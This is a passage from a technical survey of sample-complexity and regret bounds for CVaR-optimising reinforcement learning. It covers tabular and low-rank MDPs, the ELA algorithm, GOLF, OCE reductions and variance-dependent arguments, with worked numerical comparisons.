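Only one factor of S appears because the values for stage t + 1 don't depend on the samples for stage t. The simulator supplies separate samples for each stage, and planning runs backwards. The agent can therefore treat those values as a fixed function and only needs to estimate its average from the samples.

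Optimisation requires an extra factor of T in samples because the chosen policy depends on the data. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors at different stages partly cancel. If 25 stages each contribute an independent error of about 0.01, the total is typically about 0.05. A planner picks the policy with the best estimate, and that policy's errors may all point the same way, for a total of 0.25. The proof must cover this case, and reducing an error five times as large to the same level takes 25 times as many samples.

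Another technical obstacle is that the accumulated cost can take a continuum of values. Chávez and Li check the estimates on a fine grid of costs, which requires the policy to change only gradually between grid points. But the best policy usually switches abruptly, as in the two-step example, where the agent starts to gamble once the remaining budget exceeds 0.2. They therefore replace it with a policy that randomises near the switch, favouring better actions, and show that this loses little. How sharply the policy changes then affects the bound only through a logarithm. Controlling the error in the whole next-state distribution would avoid this step but bring back the extra factor of S.

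The factor 1/τ² is probably too large, because using the constant L amounts to assuming that f_θ is steep everywhere. The variance argument that gives the right rate for bandits might remove a factor of 1/τ here too.

Chávez and Li also consider control problems in which the agent knows how the state responds to an action and a random disturbance, but not how the disturbance is distributed. A shopkeeper, for example, knows how stock changes with orders and sales but not the distribution of demand. Each observation of demand gives information about every stock level, so the bound does not depend on S or A. Optimising CVaR takes on the order of T⁵(d_S + d_A)/(τ²ε²) samples, where d_S and d_A are the dimensions of the state and the action. This bound requires costs and dynamics that vary smoothly, and disturbances that are independent across stages and unaffected by the agent's actions.

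### Risk measures that no finite sample can estimate

CVaR is the mean under an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/τ. Other risk measures have no such cap. They instead assign a penalty φ(x) to multiplying a probability by x, and require the average penalty over all outcomes to be at most κ. Chávez and Li point out, citing earlier work by Li on single-stage problems, that if φ grows no faster than x, no finite sample size can guarantee a good estimate.

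The charge φ(x) = |x − 1|/2, for example, lets the adversary move a total probability of κ from good outcomes to the worst one, however rare that outcome was. With κ = 0.1, an action that always returns 1 has a worst-case mean of 1. If it instead returns 0 once in a billion attempts, the worst-case mean is 0.9. Telling these cases apart takes about a billion samples, and the number grows without limit as the failure gets rarer. Under CVaR with τ = 0.05, the same failure lowers the value by only 20 billionths.

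If φ grows faster than x, a finite sample is enough, but it may have to be very large. For the KL penalty, φ(x) = x log x − x + 1, the bound grows exponentially with κT/ε. Even in one stage with κ = 1, an event with probability below one in ten billion can lower the worst-case mean by 0.05. For the χ² penalty, which grows like x², the bound is of order 1/ε⁴. For CVaR, it remains of the usual order 1/ε² because CVaR caps x.

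### Estimating the CVaR of one fixed policy

To evaluate a single policy, one doesn't need a model of the transitions. It is enough to run the policy many times and average the worst fraction τ of the returns. Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2024), in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process*, analyse this for processes that never end and whose later costs count for less. They restart the process after a fixed number of steps, chosen so that the ignored costs are negligible. If the total discounted cost lies between −1 and 1, the estimate from m runs is then off by more than ε with probability at most about

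6 exp(−mτε²/11).

For τ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, about 105,000 runs are enough, regardless of the number of states. A model-based estimate needs far more data, but it covers every starting state, and its samples can be reused for other policies.

Thoppe and colleagues also prove that every method needs on the order of 1/ε² transitions. One proof uses a state with a cost of 2ε·exp(1/ε²), which is about 5 × 10⁴² at ε = 0.1, so that proof doesn't apply to bounded returns. The other uses a single state with a normally distributed cost, and shows that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(8√(2n)) after n transitions. This limit doesn't depend on τ, because shifting a normal distribution shifts its CVaR by the same amount at every risk tolerance. The second proof therefore shows that estimating CVaR is at least as hard as estimating a mean, but not that it is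 harder.

Estimating a policy's CVaR is harder when returns are 0 or 1. As with the two bandit arms, estimating it to within ε then takes about 1/(τε²) runs, and running the policy repeatedly achieves this rate.

### Which costs a simulator removes

To make the bounds easier to compare, returns here lie between 0 and 1, and H simulator queries count as one episode. The last column again uses S = 100, A = 10, H = 10, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms. The transition probabilities may differ between steps.

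| Task and source of data | Bound in episodes | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Known reward, real episodes, leading term only | SAH/(τε²) | 10⁸ |
| Any later reward, real episodes, lower bound | S²A/(τε²) | 10⁹ |
| Any later reward, real episodes, CVaR-RF-UCRL | S²AH²/(τ²ε²) | 10¹³ |
| Known reward, simulator | SAH/(τ²ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| One fixed policy, repeated runs | 1/(τε²) | 10⁴ |

A simulator can provide any data that real episodes can, and its bound looks worse than the first row only because that row leaves out the lower-order terms. Including them raises the guarantee for real episodes to about 1.7 × 10¹¹. The simulator's bound has no comparable terms, because the agent doesn't need optimistic values to decide where to collect data.

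A simulator doesn't remove the extra factor of S that comes from not knowing the reward in advance. If the same samples had to work for every later reward, the agent would still have to estimate the whole next-state distribution accurately.

Whether a simulator reduces the extra samples that a small τ requires depends on where the rare event occurs. In the lower bound for reward-free exploration, the agent waits about 1/τ episodes for each chance to enter the hard problem, but a simulator could let it start there directly. If the rare event is an action failing, however, the simulator produces failures as rarely as the real environment does, so the agent needs as many queries as it would need pulls in a bandit.

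## What can be proved when there are too many states to list?

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states S, even with a simulator. With camera images, S can exceed the number of steps the robot will ever take, and the bounds then guarantee nothing. Function approximation helps only if transitions from different states have something in common. Zhao and colleagues assume that these transitions share a small number of hidden features.

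### Low-rank MDPs

Suppose the robot can see a million different images and has four actions. Its transition table has four million rows, one for each image and action, and each row gives the probabilities of a million next images. Suppose also that there are only two basic distributions over next images, one for corridors and one for stairwells, and that every row is a mixture of the two. If moving forward from image s leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a stairwell with probability 0.1, then

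P(s′ | s, forward) = 0.9 · p_corridor(s′) + 0.1 · p_stairwell(s′).

This is the inner product of φ(s, a) = (0.9, 0.1) and ψ(s′) = (p_corridor(s′), p_stairwell(s′)), so the robot faces a low-rank MDP with d = 2. Writing down all the features takes about 10 million numbers, compared with four trillion for the full table.

Zhao and colleagues require only that φ(s, a) has length at most 1 and that, for any function g with values between 0 and 1, the sum of g(s′)ψ(s′) over all next states has length at most √d. The features need not be probabilities, and they can differ between the steps of an episode.

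Every tabular MDP is a low-rank MDP with d at most S, because φ(s, a) can be the row of transition probabilities and ψ(s′) can be a list with a 1 in position s′ and 0 elsewhere. Another special case is the block MDP, in which each image comes from exactly one of a small number of hidden states, such as 200 junctions, and the hidden states determine the transitions.

Linear MDPs have the same form as low-rank MDPs, but the agent knows φ in advance. In the example, the robot would start with the mixture weights for all four million pairs and have to learn only the two basic distributions. Knowing φ makes exploration much easier because the agent can tell from the start which pairs resemble each other. In a low-rank MDP, the agent has to infer this from data while using its current estimate of φ to decide where to collect more.

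### The class of candidate features

The agent picks its features from a class F of candidates, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can represent. Zhao and colleagues prove their theorem only under realizability, which means that F contains the true ψ and φ for every step. They cite earlier work showing that an assumption of this kind is necessary for guarantees that don't depend on the number of states.

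The number of episodes in the bound grows with log|F|, where |F| is the number of candidate functions. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) functions, so log|F| could be as high as about 22 million.

### ELA step by step

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, ELA, adapts Rep-UCB, Uehara and colleagues' method for maximising the mean in low-rank MDPs. In each round of H episodes, the agent does the following:

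1. It collects data. For each step h from 1 to H − 1, it starts an episode with the policy and budget from the previous round, follows that policy up to step h, and then takes two uniformly random actions in a row. It records the transitions that follow them. One more episode supplies an extra random action at the first step.
2. It fits the features by maximum likelihood. For each step, it finds the ψ̂ and φ̂ in F that make the recorded transitions most probable, by maximising the sum of log⟨ψ(s′), φ(s, a)⟩.
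3. It computes a bonus for every state-action pair from the learned features,
 bonus(s, a) = min{ α√(φ̂(s, a)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ̂(s, a)), 2 },
 where Σ̂ is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over recorded pairs.
4. It plans in the learned model. For each starting budget b between 0 and H, it finds the policy that minimises the expected shortfall minus the expected sum of bonuses. Writing V̂(b) for this minimum, it picks the budget that maximises b − V̂(b)/τ, together with the policy for that budget.

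The random actions give the agent data about choices that its current policy avoids. The robot follows its usual route to a junction, takes a random exit, and then takes another from wherever it arrives, so it also learns about places one random move away from its route.

The bonus generalises visit counting. If every pair had its own feature, Σ̂ would contain the visit counts and the bonus would be α/√(N + λ), much like the one in CVaR-UCBVI. When pairs share features, the bonus can be small even for an image the agent has never seen. Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the robot has recorded 100 transitions with features (1, 0). The square root in the bonus is then 0.10 for any other pair with features (1, 0), 0.13 for a pair with features (0.9, 0.1), and 1 for a pair with features (0, 1). Like the simpler bonus of CVaR-UCBVI, this bonus does not depend on the remaining budget.

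### What the theorem guarantees

Each reward lies between 0 and 1 here, so returns lie between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gaps of the policies chosen in K rounds add up to at most

Õ( H³Ad² √(K log(|F|/δ)) / τ ),

and the number of episodes that suffices for an ε-optimal policy is

Õ( H⁷A²d⁴ log(|F|/δ) / (τ²ε²) ).

The number of states, S, appears in neither expression. Zhao and colleagues describe these as the first such bounds for CVaR with function approximation. For H = A = d = 10, τ = 0.05 and an error of one tenth of the range of returns (ε = 1), the second expression is 4 × 10¹⁵ times log|F|, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

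The bound depends on A and d in the same way as Rep-UCB's bound for the mean, but it grows with H⁷ instead of H⁵. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher power of H partly to transition probabilities that differ between steps, and they expect a variance-based bonus to remove a factor of H². They prove no lower bound for low-rank MDPs but conjecture one of order HAd/(τε²), which would leave their upper bound with an extra factor of 1/τ.

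### Why the bonuses are enough

The proof starts with a simulation lemma, which turns errors in the learned model into errors in the shortfall. Let f_h(s, a) be the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the learned and true transition probabilities at step h. For any policy and starting budget, the expected shortfalls in the two models differ by at most

H · Σ E[f_h(s_h, a_h)], summed over the steps of the episode.

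This follows from replacing the true probabilities with the learned ones one step at a time. The expected shortfall from any next state lies between 0 and H, so each replacement changes the overall expectation by at most H times the expected value of f_h.

The next part of the proof must show that the agent's plan is optimistic. In CVaR-UCBVI, the bonus covers the estimation error at every state separately, but maximum likelihood gives a weaker guarantee. After k rounds, the average of f² over the states and actions in the data is at most about log(|F|Hk/δ)/k, but f can still be large for particular images. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove optimism only at the starting state, which is enough for the regret argument.

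They do this by following the optimal policy through the learned model and comparing the total error with the total bonus. In the learned model, the next image depends on the current pair only through φ̂(s, a). If these features resemble those in the data, the model is accurate on average for the images likely to come next. The bonus at one step therefore covers the expected error at the next. The first step has no earlier bonus to cover its error, so the estimated shortfall at the start can be too high by about H√(A log(|F|Hk/δ)/k). This excess shrinks as k grows and adds only a term of order √K to the total.

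The last step is to show that the bonuses add up to no more than order √K. When the features are fixed, this follows from the elliptical potential lemma. Each time the agent tries a pair with unfamiliar features, Σ grows in the direction of those features, so they can't stay unfamiliar for long. Over K rounds, the expected values of √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) add up to at most about √(dK). But ELA refits its features in every round, so a pair that was familiar under the old features may be unfamiliar under the new ones.

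Zhao and colleagues solve this by looking one step back again, this time in the real environment, where the next image depends on the current pair only through the true features φ*. The expected bonus at one step is therefore at most a multiple of √(φ*ᵀΣ*⁻¹φ*) at the step before, where Σ* uses the true features. The true features never change, so the lemma applies to them. The agent doesn't need to know φ*, which appears only in the proof. A factor of A enters because each action in the data was chosen with probability 1/A, whereas a policy may choose one action with certainty.

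The published algorithm caps the bonus at 2, which is too low because a wrong prediction of the next image can change the expected shortfall by as much as H. Raising the cap to 2H restores the optimism argument. It also makes one later term in the proof larger by a factor of H, but the published bound on that term is already loose by a factor of H, so the theorem's rate doesn't change.

### A planner that runs in polynomial time

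ELA requires the agent to plan exactly in the learned model, which is impossible if it can't list the states. A second version, ELLA, replaces exact planning with CVaR-LSVI, a form of least-squares value iteration. The planner rounds rewards to multiples of a small number υ and treats each starting budget on the grid separately. It simulates an episode in the learned model, fits the expected shortfall at each step as a linear function of the features, and subtracts a bonus for features it has seldom simulated. It then simulates the next episode with the policy that looks best under the new estimates. After many repetitions, it tests every policy it has tried in further simulated episodes and keeps the one with the lowest average shortfall.

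A linear function is enough because the learned next-state probabilities are linear in φ̂. Combining φ̂ with the reward probabilities gives d(1 + 1/υ) features, which also account for the change in the budget. None of this uses real episodes, so ELLA has the same sample complexity as ELA.

If rewards already lie on a grid of spacing υ, the running time is of order

H¹⁹A³d¹² log(|F|/δ) / (υ¹⁰τ⁶ε⁶).

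In the earlier case with H = A = d = 10, and with rewards of 0 or 1 (so υ = 1), this comes to about 6 × 10⁴¹ operations times log|F|. Even without the factor of log|F|, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ years. For continuous rewards, Zhao and colleagues set υ = ετ/(3H), and the running time rises to the order of H²⁹A³d¹²/(τ¹⁶ε¹⁶). As in the tabular setting, their allowance for rounding contains an unnecessary factor of 1/τ, so υ = ε/(3H) is enough. This removes ten of the sixteen factors of 1/τ, which reduces the running time by a factor of about 10¹³ at τ = 0.05.

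The polynomial running time also depends on an oracle, a subroutine that solves the maximum-likelihood problem exactly and whose own running time Zhao and colleagues don't count. ELLA calls the oracle about once per episode. If F is a class of neural networks, ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best candidate. The theorem therefore shows that CVaR doesn't add an exponential amount of computation to planning, but ELLA is not a practical algorithm.

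### From any optimistic learner to a CVaR guarantee

Zhao and colleagues obtained their result by reworking the proof for Rep-UCB with shortfalls in place of rewards. Wang, Liang and colleagues show that one argument can replace this kind of rework, for CVaR and for every other optimized certainty equivalent (OCE). For a utility function u, the OCE of a return X is

OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

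The scale of u determines how much harder the risk measure is to learn than the mean. Let U be the largest absolute value of u(t) for t between −1 and 1.

| Risk measure | Utility u(t) | U |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 1 |
| CVaR | min(t/τ, 0) | 1/τ |
| Entropic risk, β < 0 | (exp(βt) − 1)/β | (exp(\|β\|) − 1)/\|β\| |
| Mean minus c times the variance | t − ct², constant once t exceeds 1/(2c) | 1 + c |

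CVaR at τ = 0.05 has U = 20, about the same as entropic risk with β = −4.5.

Returns now lie between 0 and 1. In the augmented MDP, the agent receives a single reward, u(−b), at the end of the episode, where b is the remaining budget. For CVaR, this reward is minus the shortfall divided by τ. Maximising its mean is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so the agent can use an existing algorithm that does not account for risk.

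Before episode k, the learner must announce an estimate V̂_k(b) of the highest expected reward achievable from each starting budget b. The agent chooses the budget b̂_k that maximises b + V̂_k(b), and the learner plays a policy π_k from there. Write V*(b) for the true highest value and V^π(b) for the value of policy π. The learner has to satisfy two conditions:

- V̂_k(b) is at least V*(b) − e_k for every b, where e_k is a small error.
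- Whatever starting budgets it receives, the differences V̂_k(b̂_k) − V^{π_k}(b̂_k) add up to at most U · Reg(K) over K episodes, where Reg(K) grows more slowly than K.

The proof takes three lines. If b* is the best starting budget,

OCE* = b* + V*(b*) ≤ b* + V̂_k(b*) + e_k ≤ b̂_k + V̂_k(b̂_k) + e_k.

The last step holds because b̂_k maximises b + V̂_k(b). The OCE of the policy played is a maximum over b, so it is at least the value at b̂_k:

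OCE(π_k) ≥ b̂_k + V^{π_k}(b̂_k).

Subtracting and adding up over the episodes gives

Σ (OCE* − OCE(π_k)) ≤ U · Reg(K) + Σ e_k.

The regret proof for CVaR-UCBVI has the same structure. Wang, Liang and colleagues separate the steps about the risk measure from those about exploration, and the two conditions now cover everything about exploration.

With UCB-VI as the learner, e_k is zero and the CVaR regret bound is √(SAHK)/τ, apart from logarithms and lower-order terms. This is the same leading term as for CVaR-UCBVI with its simpler bonus. With Rep-UCB, the regret bound is H³Ad²√K/τ, as for ELA. The augmented MDP is neither tabular nor low-rank, even if the original MDP is, but UCB-VI and Rep-UCB still work because they need to model only the original transitions.

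The factor U = 1/τ is larger than necessary for CVaR. Wang, Liang and colleagues also consider learners whose regret depends on the variance of the final reward, with a bound of the form √(C₁ · total variance) + C₂. The leading term is then of order √(C₁K/τ), by the same variance argument as in the tabular setting. Wang, Liang and colleagues also impose the density condition that Chen later removed. Variance-dependent bounds already exist for maximising the mean in low-rank MDPs, so an improvement from 1/τ to 1/√τ looks attainable there if someone shows that a learner with such a bound meets both conditions in the augmented MDP.

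### Exogenous block MDPs

The reduction also covers problems in which learning a model is impractical. Suppose the robot's camera shows which of 200 junctions it is at, along with passers-by, changing daylight and advertising screens. The robot's actions determine its next junction but don't affect these surroundings, yet a model of the next image would have to predict both. If the surroundings have 1,000 configurations, the rank d can be as high as 200,000, and ELA's bound grows with d⁴.

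In an exogenous block MDP, the hidden state has an endogenous part, which can take only Z values and responds to the agent's actions, and an exogenous part, which can be arbitrarily large and evolves regardless of them. Each observation determines both parts, but the agent doesn't know the function that recovers them.

For these problems, Wang, Liang and colleagues use GOLF, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues that does not model the transitions. It starts with a class F of candidate value functions that each predict the final reward for every state, remaining budget and action. It compares each candidate's predictions at consecutive steps of the recorded transitions and discards the candidate if their squared disagreement is clearly larger than noise would explain. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest value at the start, acts on it for an episode, and repeats the check with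 the new data.

With GOLF as the learner, the reduction gives a CVaR regret of at most

Õ( (H/τ) √(|B| Z A K log(|F|/δ)) ),

where B is the set of values that the return can take. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe this as the first risk-sensitive bound for exogenous block MDPs. The size of the exogenous part doesn't appear in it. The passers-by look the same, statistically, whichever policy the robot follows. Data spread evenly over 200 junctions and four actions therefore represent every policy's experience to within a factor of 800, which is ZA. Research on GOLF calls this factor coverability.

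The set B appears because GOLF, unlike a model-based learner, has to learn how values change with the budget. The theorem therefore requires returns to take finitely many values. If a delivery either succeeds or fails, B has two elements and its effect on the bound is negligible. If the return can be any multiple of 0.01, |B| is 101 and the bound rises about sevenfold. The proof uses |B| as the number of possible remaining budgets, but there can be more, because the remaining budget is the starting budget minus the rewards so far and can be negative. If rewards and starting budgets are evenly spaced, there are about twice as many, which is harmless. If rewards are irregular, there can be many more, so |B| is best read as the number of different budgets the agent may face.

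GOLF's other condition is completeness, which means that the values implied at step h by any candidate function for step h + 1 must themselves form a candidate for step h. This is more demanding than realizability because adding functions to a class that contains the truth can break completeness, since each new function brings its own requirement. In the augmented MDP, the requirement also covers the budget. Wang, Liang and colleagues note that learners for the mean need completeness too, unless the agent can restart a simulator from states it has already visited.

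GOLF also works in low-rank MDPs, where dA replaces ZA in the bound. This bound is much smaller than ELA's. With H = A = d = 10, τ = 0.05, |B| = 101 and an error of one tenth of the range, it corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁰ log|F| episodes instead of 4 × 10¹⁵ log|F|, although the two classes F contain different kinds of functions. Unlike ELA's, it is also a regret bound in the strict sense. However, no efficient method is known for searching all the surviving candidates, so the bound shows how few episodes could be enough but does not provide a way to run GOLF on a large problem.

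### Unknown rewards and recorded data

All these results assume that the agent observes numerical rewards. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that instead learns a parametrised reward function from human comparisons, some of which may be corrupted. In each comparison, a person judges an episode against the same reference episode, so the agent can learn only how much better or worse the episode was, not its return. Measuring returns relative to the reference episode lowers every policy's CVaR by the same constant, the reference episode's return. The gaps between policies, and therefore the agent's regret, are unchanged, so the usual definition of CVaR regret still applies.

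Another 2026 paper, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, studies learners that, like GOLF, estimate values without a model. It reformulates CVaR for episodes of unlimited length so that the agent receives feedback throughout the episode, much as Chávez and Li's construction does for a fixed horizon. The paper proves that a version of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, converges for finite MDPs, and bounds the loss from rounding the budget to a grid. A neural network could avoid the grid by taking the exact budget as an input, but the paper leaves function approximation to future work.

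Sometimes the agent can't explore and has to learn offline, from episodes that someone else recorded. Wang, Liang and colleagues point out that existing offline methods based on return distributions optimise the risk of the remaining return at each step. This procedure can fail to converge because no Bellman equation describes it.

The tools behind ELA suggest what an offline guarantee for the CVaR of the whole episode requires. Suppose the records contain n independent transitions for each step, and that a policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the records do. For returns between 0 and 1, maximum likelihood and the simulation lemma then imply that the learned model predicts the policy's CVaR to within about

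(H/τ) √(C log(|F|H/δ)/n).

Unlike ELA, which is optimistic, the agent can choose a policy pessimistically. It keeps every model in F that fits the records nearly as well as the best one, scores each policy by its lowest CVaR among those models, and picks the policy with the highest score. With high probability, the true model is among those it keeps, so the chosen policy's true CVaR is at least its score. The chosen policy's CVaR is therefore below any other policy's by at most about the error above, with C measured for that other policy. The records need to cover only one good policy, and not its budgets, which the agent can compute.

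With H = 10, C = 10, τ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, this requires about 4 × 10⁷ log|F| transitions per step. Keeping C small may be harder than collecting that much data. If the good policy sometimes reaches a state that never occurs in the recorded process, such as the aftermath of a rare failure, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however many records there are.

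## How large is the gap between tabular and function-approximation results?

The bounds for low-rank MDPs do not depend on the number of states S, but they contain higher powers of almost every other parameter. A tabular MDP is also a low-rank MDP with rank d at most S, so one can apply both kinds of bound to the same problem and compare the numbers of episodes they give.

### One problem, two kinds of bound

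The table gives the number of episodes that suffices for a CVaR within ε of the best, omitting constants and logarithms, when returns lie between 0 and 1. Each bound is the product of the entries for τ, horizon, actions and size, divided by ε². B is the set of possible returns, and F is the class of candidate functions. The row for GOLF is inferred from a bound that Wang, Liang and colleagues prove for exogenous block MDPs, which grows with the number of endogenous states, Z. The row replaces Z with d because, in a low-rank MDP, a single distribution over states can represent every policy's visits to within a factor of about d.

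| Result | τ | Horizon | Actions | Size of the problem | Main assumptions | Computation | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, Chen, leading term | 1/τ | none | A | S | known rewards, same transitions at every step | polynomial in S | SA/(τε²) |
| Low-rank, ELA, Zhao and colleagues | 1/τ² | H⁵ | A² | d⁴ log\|F\| | F contains the true features | polynomial in d, given an exact maximum-likelihood oracle | dA/(τε²) |
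| Low-rank, GOLF, adapted from the exogenous block MDP bound of Wang, Liang and colleagues | 1/τ² | H² | A | d\|B\| log\|F\| | F is complete, returns take finitely many values | no efficient method known | dA/(τε²) |

With S = d = 100, A = 10, H = 10, τ = 0.01 and an error of one tenth of the range of returns, the leading term of the tabular bound is 10⁷ episodes and ELA's bound is 10²¹. Of the fourteen orders of magnitude between them, six come from d⁴ replacing S, five from H⁵, two from the extra factor of 1/τ and one from the extra factor of A.

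The figure for ELA leaves out log|F|, which is large if the class has to contain every possible transition table. Such a table has S²A = 100,000 probabilities for each step, so log|F| is at least of that order, which raises the bound to about 10²⁶. The tabular figure is also too low, because it leaves out lower-order terms and assumes that transition probabilities are the same at every step, whereas ELA allows them to differ. Correcting for both raises Chen's bound to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ episodes, and the ratio between the two guarantees is then about 6 × 10¹⁴.

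The difference in computation is even larger. If each reward is 0 or 1, the tabular recursion needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ elementary operations over those 1.7 × 10¹¹ episodes. The bound for ELLA, the version of ELA with a polynomial-time planner, is 10⁵⁸ log|F|.

### Where generalisation wins

Function approximation has no advantage in a problem with 100 states. It helps when S grows and d does not. If d stays at 10 however many states there are, and the other numbers are unchanged, ELA's bound is 10¹⁷ log|F|. When transitions can differ between steps, the leading tabular term is 10⁶S and the largest lower-order term is 10⁷S². The tabular guarantee therefore becomes weaker than ELA's once S exceeds about 10⁵√(log|F|). If better proofs removed the lower-order terms, the threshold would be 10¹¹ log|F|.

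For a class with log|F| equal to a million, these thresholds are 10⁸ and 10¹⁷ states. A camera with 8 × 8 black-and-white pixels can produce 2⁶⁴ images, about 2 × 10¹⁹, which exceeds both. A sharper camera raises S further, but d stays at 200 if the images still show only the same 200 junctions. If richer images come with new dynamics, the advantage shrinks quickly, because doubling d multiplies ELA's bound by 16.

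### How much of the gap comes from CVaR

At τ = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, the leading tabular term in the 100-state case is 10⁵ and ELA's bound is 10¹⁷. Twelve of the gap's fourteen orders of magnitude are therefore present even when the agent ignores risk. ELA takes its powers of d and A from Rep-UCB.

Some of this is loose algebra. The scale α of ELA's bonus is of order H√(A + d²). At the end of their proof, Zhao and colleagues replace the sum A + d² with the much larger product Ad², and they cover two separate terms with one expression that combines the worst factors of each. If one keeps the sum and adds the two terms, the same proof gives, for d² of at least A, a bound of order

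(H⁵d³ + H³Ad⁴) log|F| / (τ²ε²).

With 100 states, this is about 10¹⁸ log|F| instead of 10²¹ log|F|. Zhao and colleagues do not state this refinement, which is an inference from the published proof.

The adapted GOLF bound is smaller still, at about 10¹³ log|F| with 101 possible returns, although its F contains value functions instead of models. If the adaptation is right, low-rank structure does not by itself make a factor of d⁴ or H⁵ unavoidable.

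A lower bound can be derived from the proof of Wang and colleagues' tabular regret bound, which compares nearly identical problems and also gives a sample size of SA/(τε²). Their hard problems are trees in which each branch leads to its own state, so the rank d is of the same order as S. Low-rank learning therefore needs at least about dA/(τε²) episodes in the worst case, or 10⁷ with these numbers. A small class F does not lower this bound, because the proof needs only about dA candidate models. Zhao and colleagues also cap the reward at each step, but this changes only the constant if a successful agent's reward is spread over half of the episode.

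The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues conjecture, HAd/(τε²), would be 10⁸. They base it on lower bounds for the mean in low-rank MDPs and on the tabular bound for CVaR. The formula makes sense only for returns between 0 and 1. For returns between 0 and H, which the rest of their paper uses, it would be a factor of H smaller than the bound the tabular argument already implies.

In this case, low-rank learning needs at least 10⁷ episodes and, if F is complete, at most 10¹³ log|F|, by the adapted GOLF bound. For algorithms with efficient planning, the known upper bound is about 10¹⁸ log|F|. Nobody has shown that efficient planning requires extra episodes.

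### How much of the variance argument carries over

Both low-rank bounds contain 1/τ², while the lower bound contains only 1/τ. In the tabular setting, Chen removed the extra factor from the leading term by showing that the chosen budget limits the variance of the shortfall to about τ.

The step about the budget also works for ELA. A starting budget of 0 has no shortfall in any learned model, and subtracting bonuses can only lower the estimated shortfall, so the budget ELA picks again has a score of at least 0. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the true shortfall is then at most τ plus the amount by which ELA underestimates the shortfall. This too is an inference, but it relies only on ELA's rule for picking its budget.

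ELA's proof cannot use the small variance because it measures model error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Total variation is half the sum of absolute differences in the simulation lemma. The lemma multiplies this error by the full range of the shortfall, and the CVaR formula then divides the product by τ.

Suppose an action fails with probability 0.001, giving a return of 0 instead of 1, and the learned model predicts that it never fails. The total variation distance between the model and the truth is 0.001. At τ = 0.01, the model predicts a CVaR of 1 but the true CVaR is 0.9, so a model error of 0.001 causes a CVaR error of 0.1. Model errors can add up over the steps of an episode. To guarantee that the predicted CVaR is within 0.1 of the true value over ten steps, the total variation distance must average at most 0.0001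 per step.

No proof can avoid this amplification, since the example attains it. But a proof can reduce the number of samples required to estimate a small probability. Estimating a probability near 1% to within 0.001 takes far fewer samples than estimating one near 50% to the same accuracy, and total variation does not distinguish between the two cases.

Maximum likelihood does make use of the difference. The standard analysis bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. For example, failure rates of 1% and 0.9% give CVaRs of 0 and 0.1 at τ = 0.01. Their total variation is 0.001, so a bound of log|F|/n on its square distinguishes the two rates after a million times log|F| transitions. Their squared Hellinger distance is about 0.000013, so the same bound on that distance distinguishes them after about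 75,000 times log|F| transitions. The saving grows in proportion to 1/τ, the factor separating ELA's bound from the lower bound. Zhao and colleagues lose this saving when they convert their bound to total variation.

Using Hellinger distance would not be enough, because the tabular bonus also needs upper and lower estimates that hold at every state and budget. Maximum likelihood controls the model's error only on average over the data. Even if the average of the squared error f² is at most 0.001, the model can be completely wrong (f = 2) about images that make up 0.025% of the data. ELA guarantees optimism only at the starting state, so it has no valid range for the shortfall at those images and cannot compute a reliable variance there.

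### What a variance-dependent learner would give

Chen also applies the variance argument to the reduction of Wang, Liang and colleagues, which does not require a table. The result has two conditions:

- The learner's estimate of the best achievable value is never too low, for any starting budget.
- The learner's total error R over K episodes, measured in units of shortfall, is at most √(C₁ · V) + C₂, where V is the sum of the variances of the final shortfall.

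The CVaR regret is then at most

2√(C₁K/τ) + (C₁ + 2C₂)/τ,

with no assumption that returns are continuous. The comparison with a budget of 0 gives V ≤ Kτ + R, and therefore

R ≤ √(C₁(Kτ + R)) + C₂.

R appears on both sides, but only under a square root on the right, so solving for it gives R ≤ 2√(C₁Kτ) + C₁ + 2C₂. Dividing by τ gives the regret bound.

The leading term requires about 4C₁/(τε²) episodes, and the C₂ term adds about 2C₂/(τε). At ε = 0.1, the C₂ term is the larger of the two once C₂ exceeds 20C₁. A low-rank learner with a small C₁ and a very large C₂ would therefore have the same problem as the tabular results, where the leading term improved a great deal but the overall guarantee hardly changed.

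ELA currently meets neither condition, but it can easily be changed to meet the one about optimism. Its estimate of the shortfall at the start can be too high, but only by a known amount that comes from the error at the first step, and the agent can subtract this amount. The subtraction adds about √(AK log|F|) to the total error, however small the variance is. After division by τ, this requires about A log|F|/(τ²ε²) rounds. With τ = 0.01 that is 10⁷ log|F| rounds of ten episodes each, far below ELA's present bound. For small enough τ, however, this 1/τ² term would dominate a 1/τ term, so proving the 1/τ rate also requires treating the first step more carefully.

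The harder condition is the one about variance, and a regret bound that satisfies it is called a second-order bound. Wang, Liang and colleagues show that a second-order bound for the learner is enough to recover the tight CVaR rate in tabular MDPs, and they regard this as the main idea behind the more complicated original proof. They expect this idea to lead to tighter risk-sensitive bounds elsewhere, because recent work on learning whole return distributions has produced second-order bounds for much more general MDPs. Their own low-rank bound relies on Rep-UCB and does not use a second-order bound.

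Applying a second-order bound to CVaR in a low-rank MDP requires proving it in the augmented MDP for whatever sequence of starting budgets the algorithm picks. A learner that estimates return distributions directly, without a model of the transitions, also needs a class of distributions that covers the budgets. There is no obvious mathematical reason why such a proof should fail, so the 1/τ² in the low-rank bounds is probably an artifact of the existing proofs. At τ = 0.01, removing one factor of 1/τ would divide ELA's bound by 100, closing only two of the fourteen orders of magnitude in the gap.

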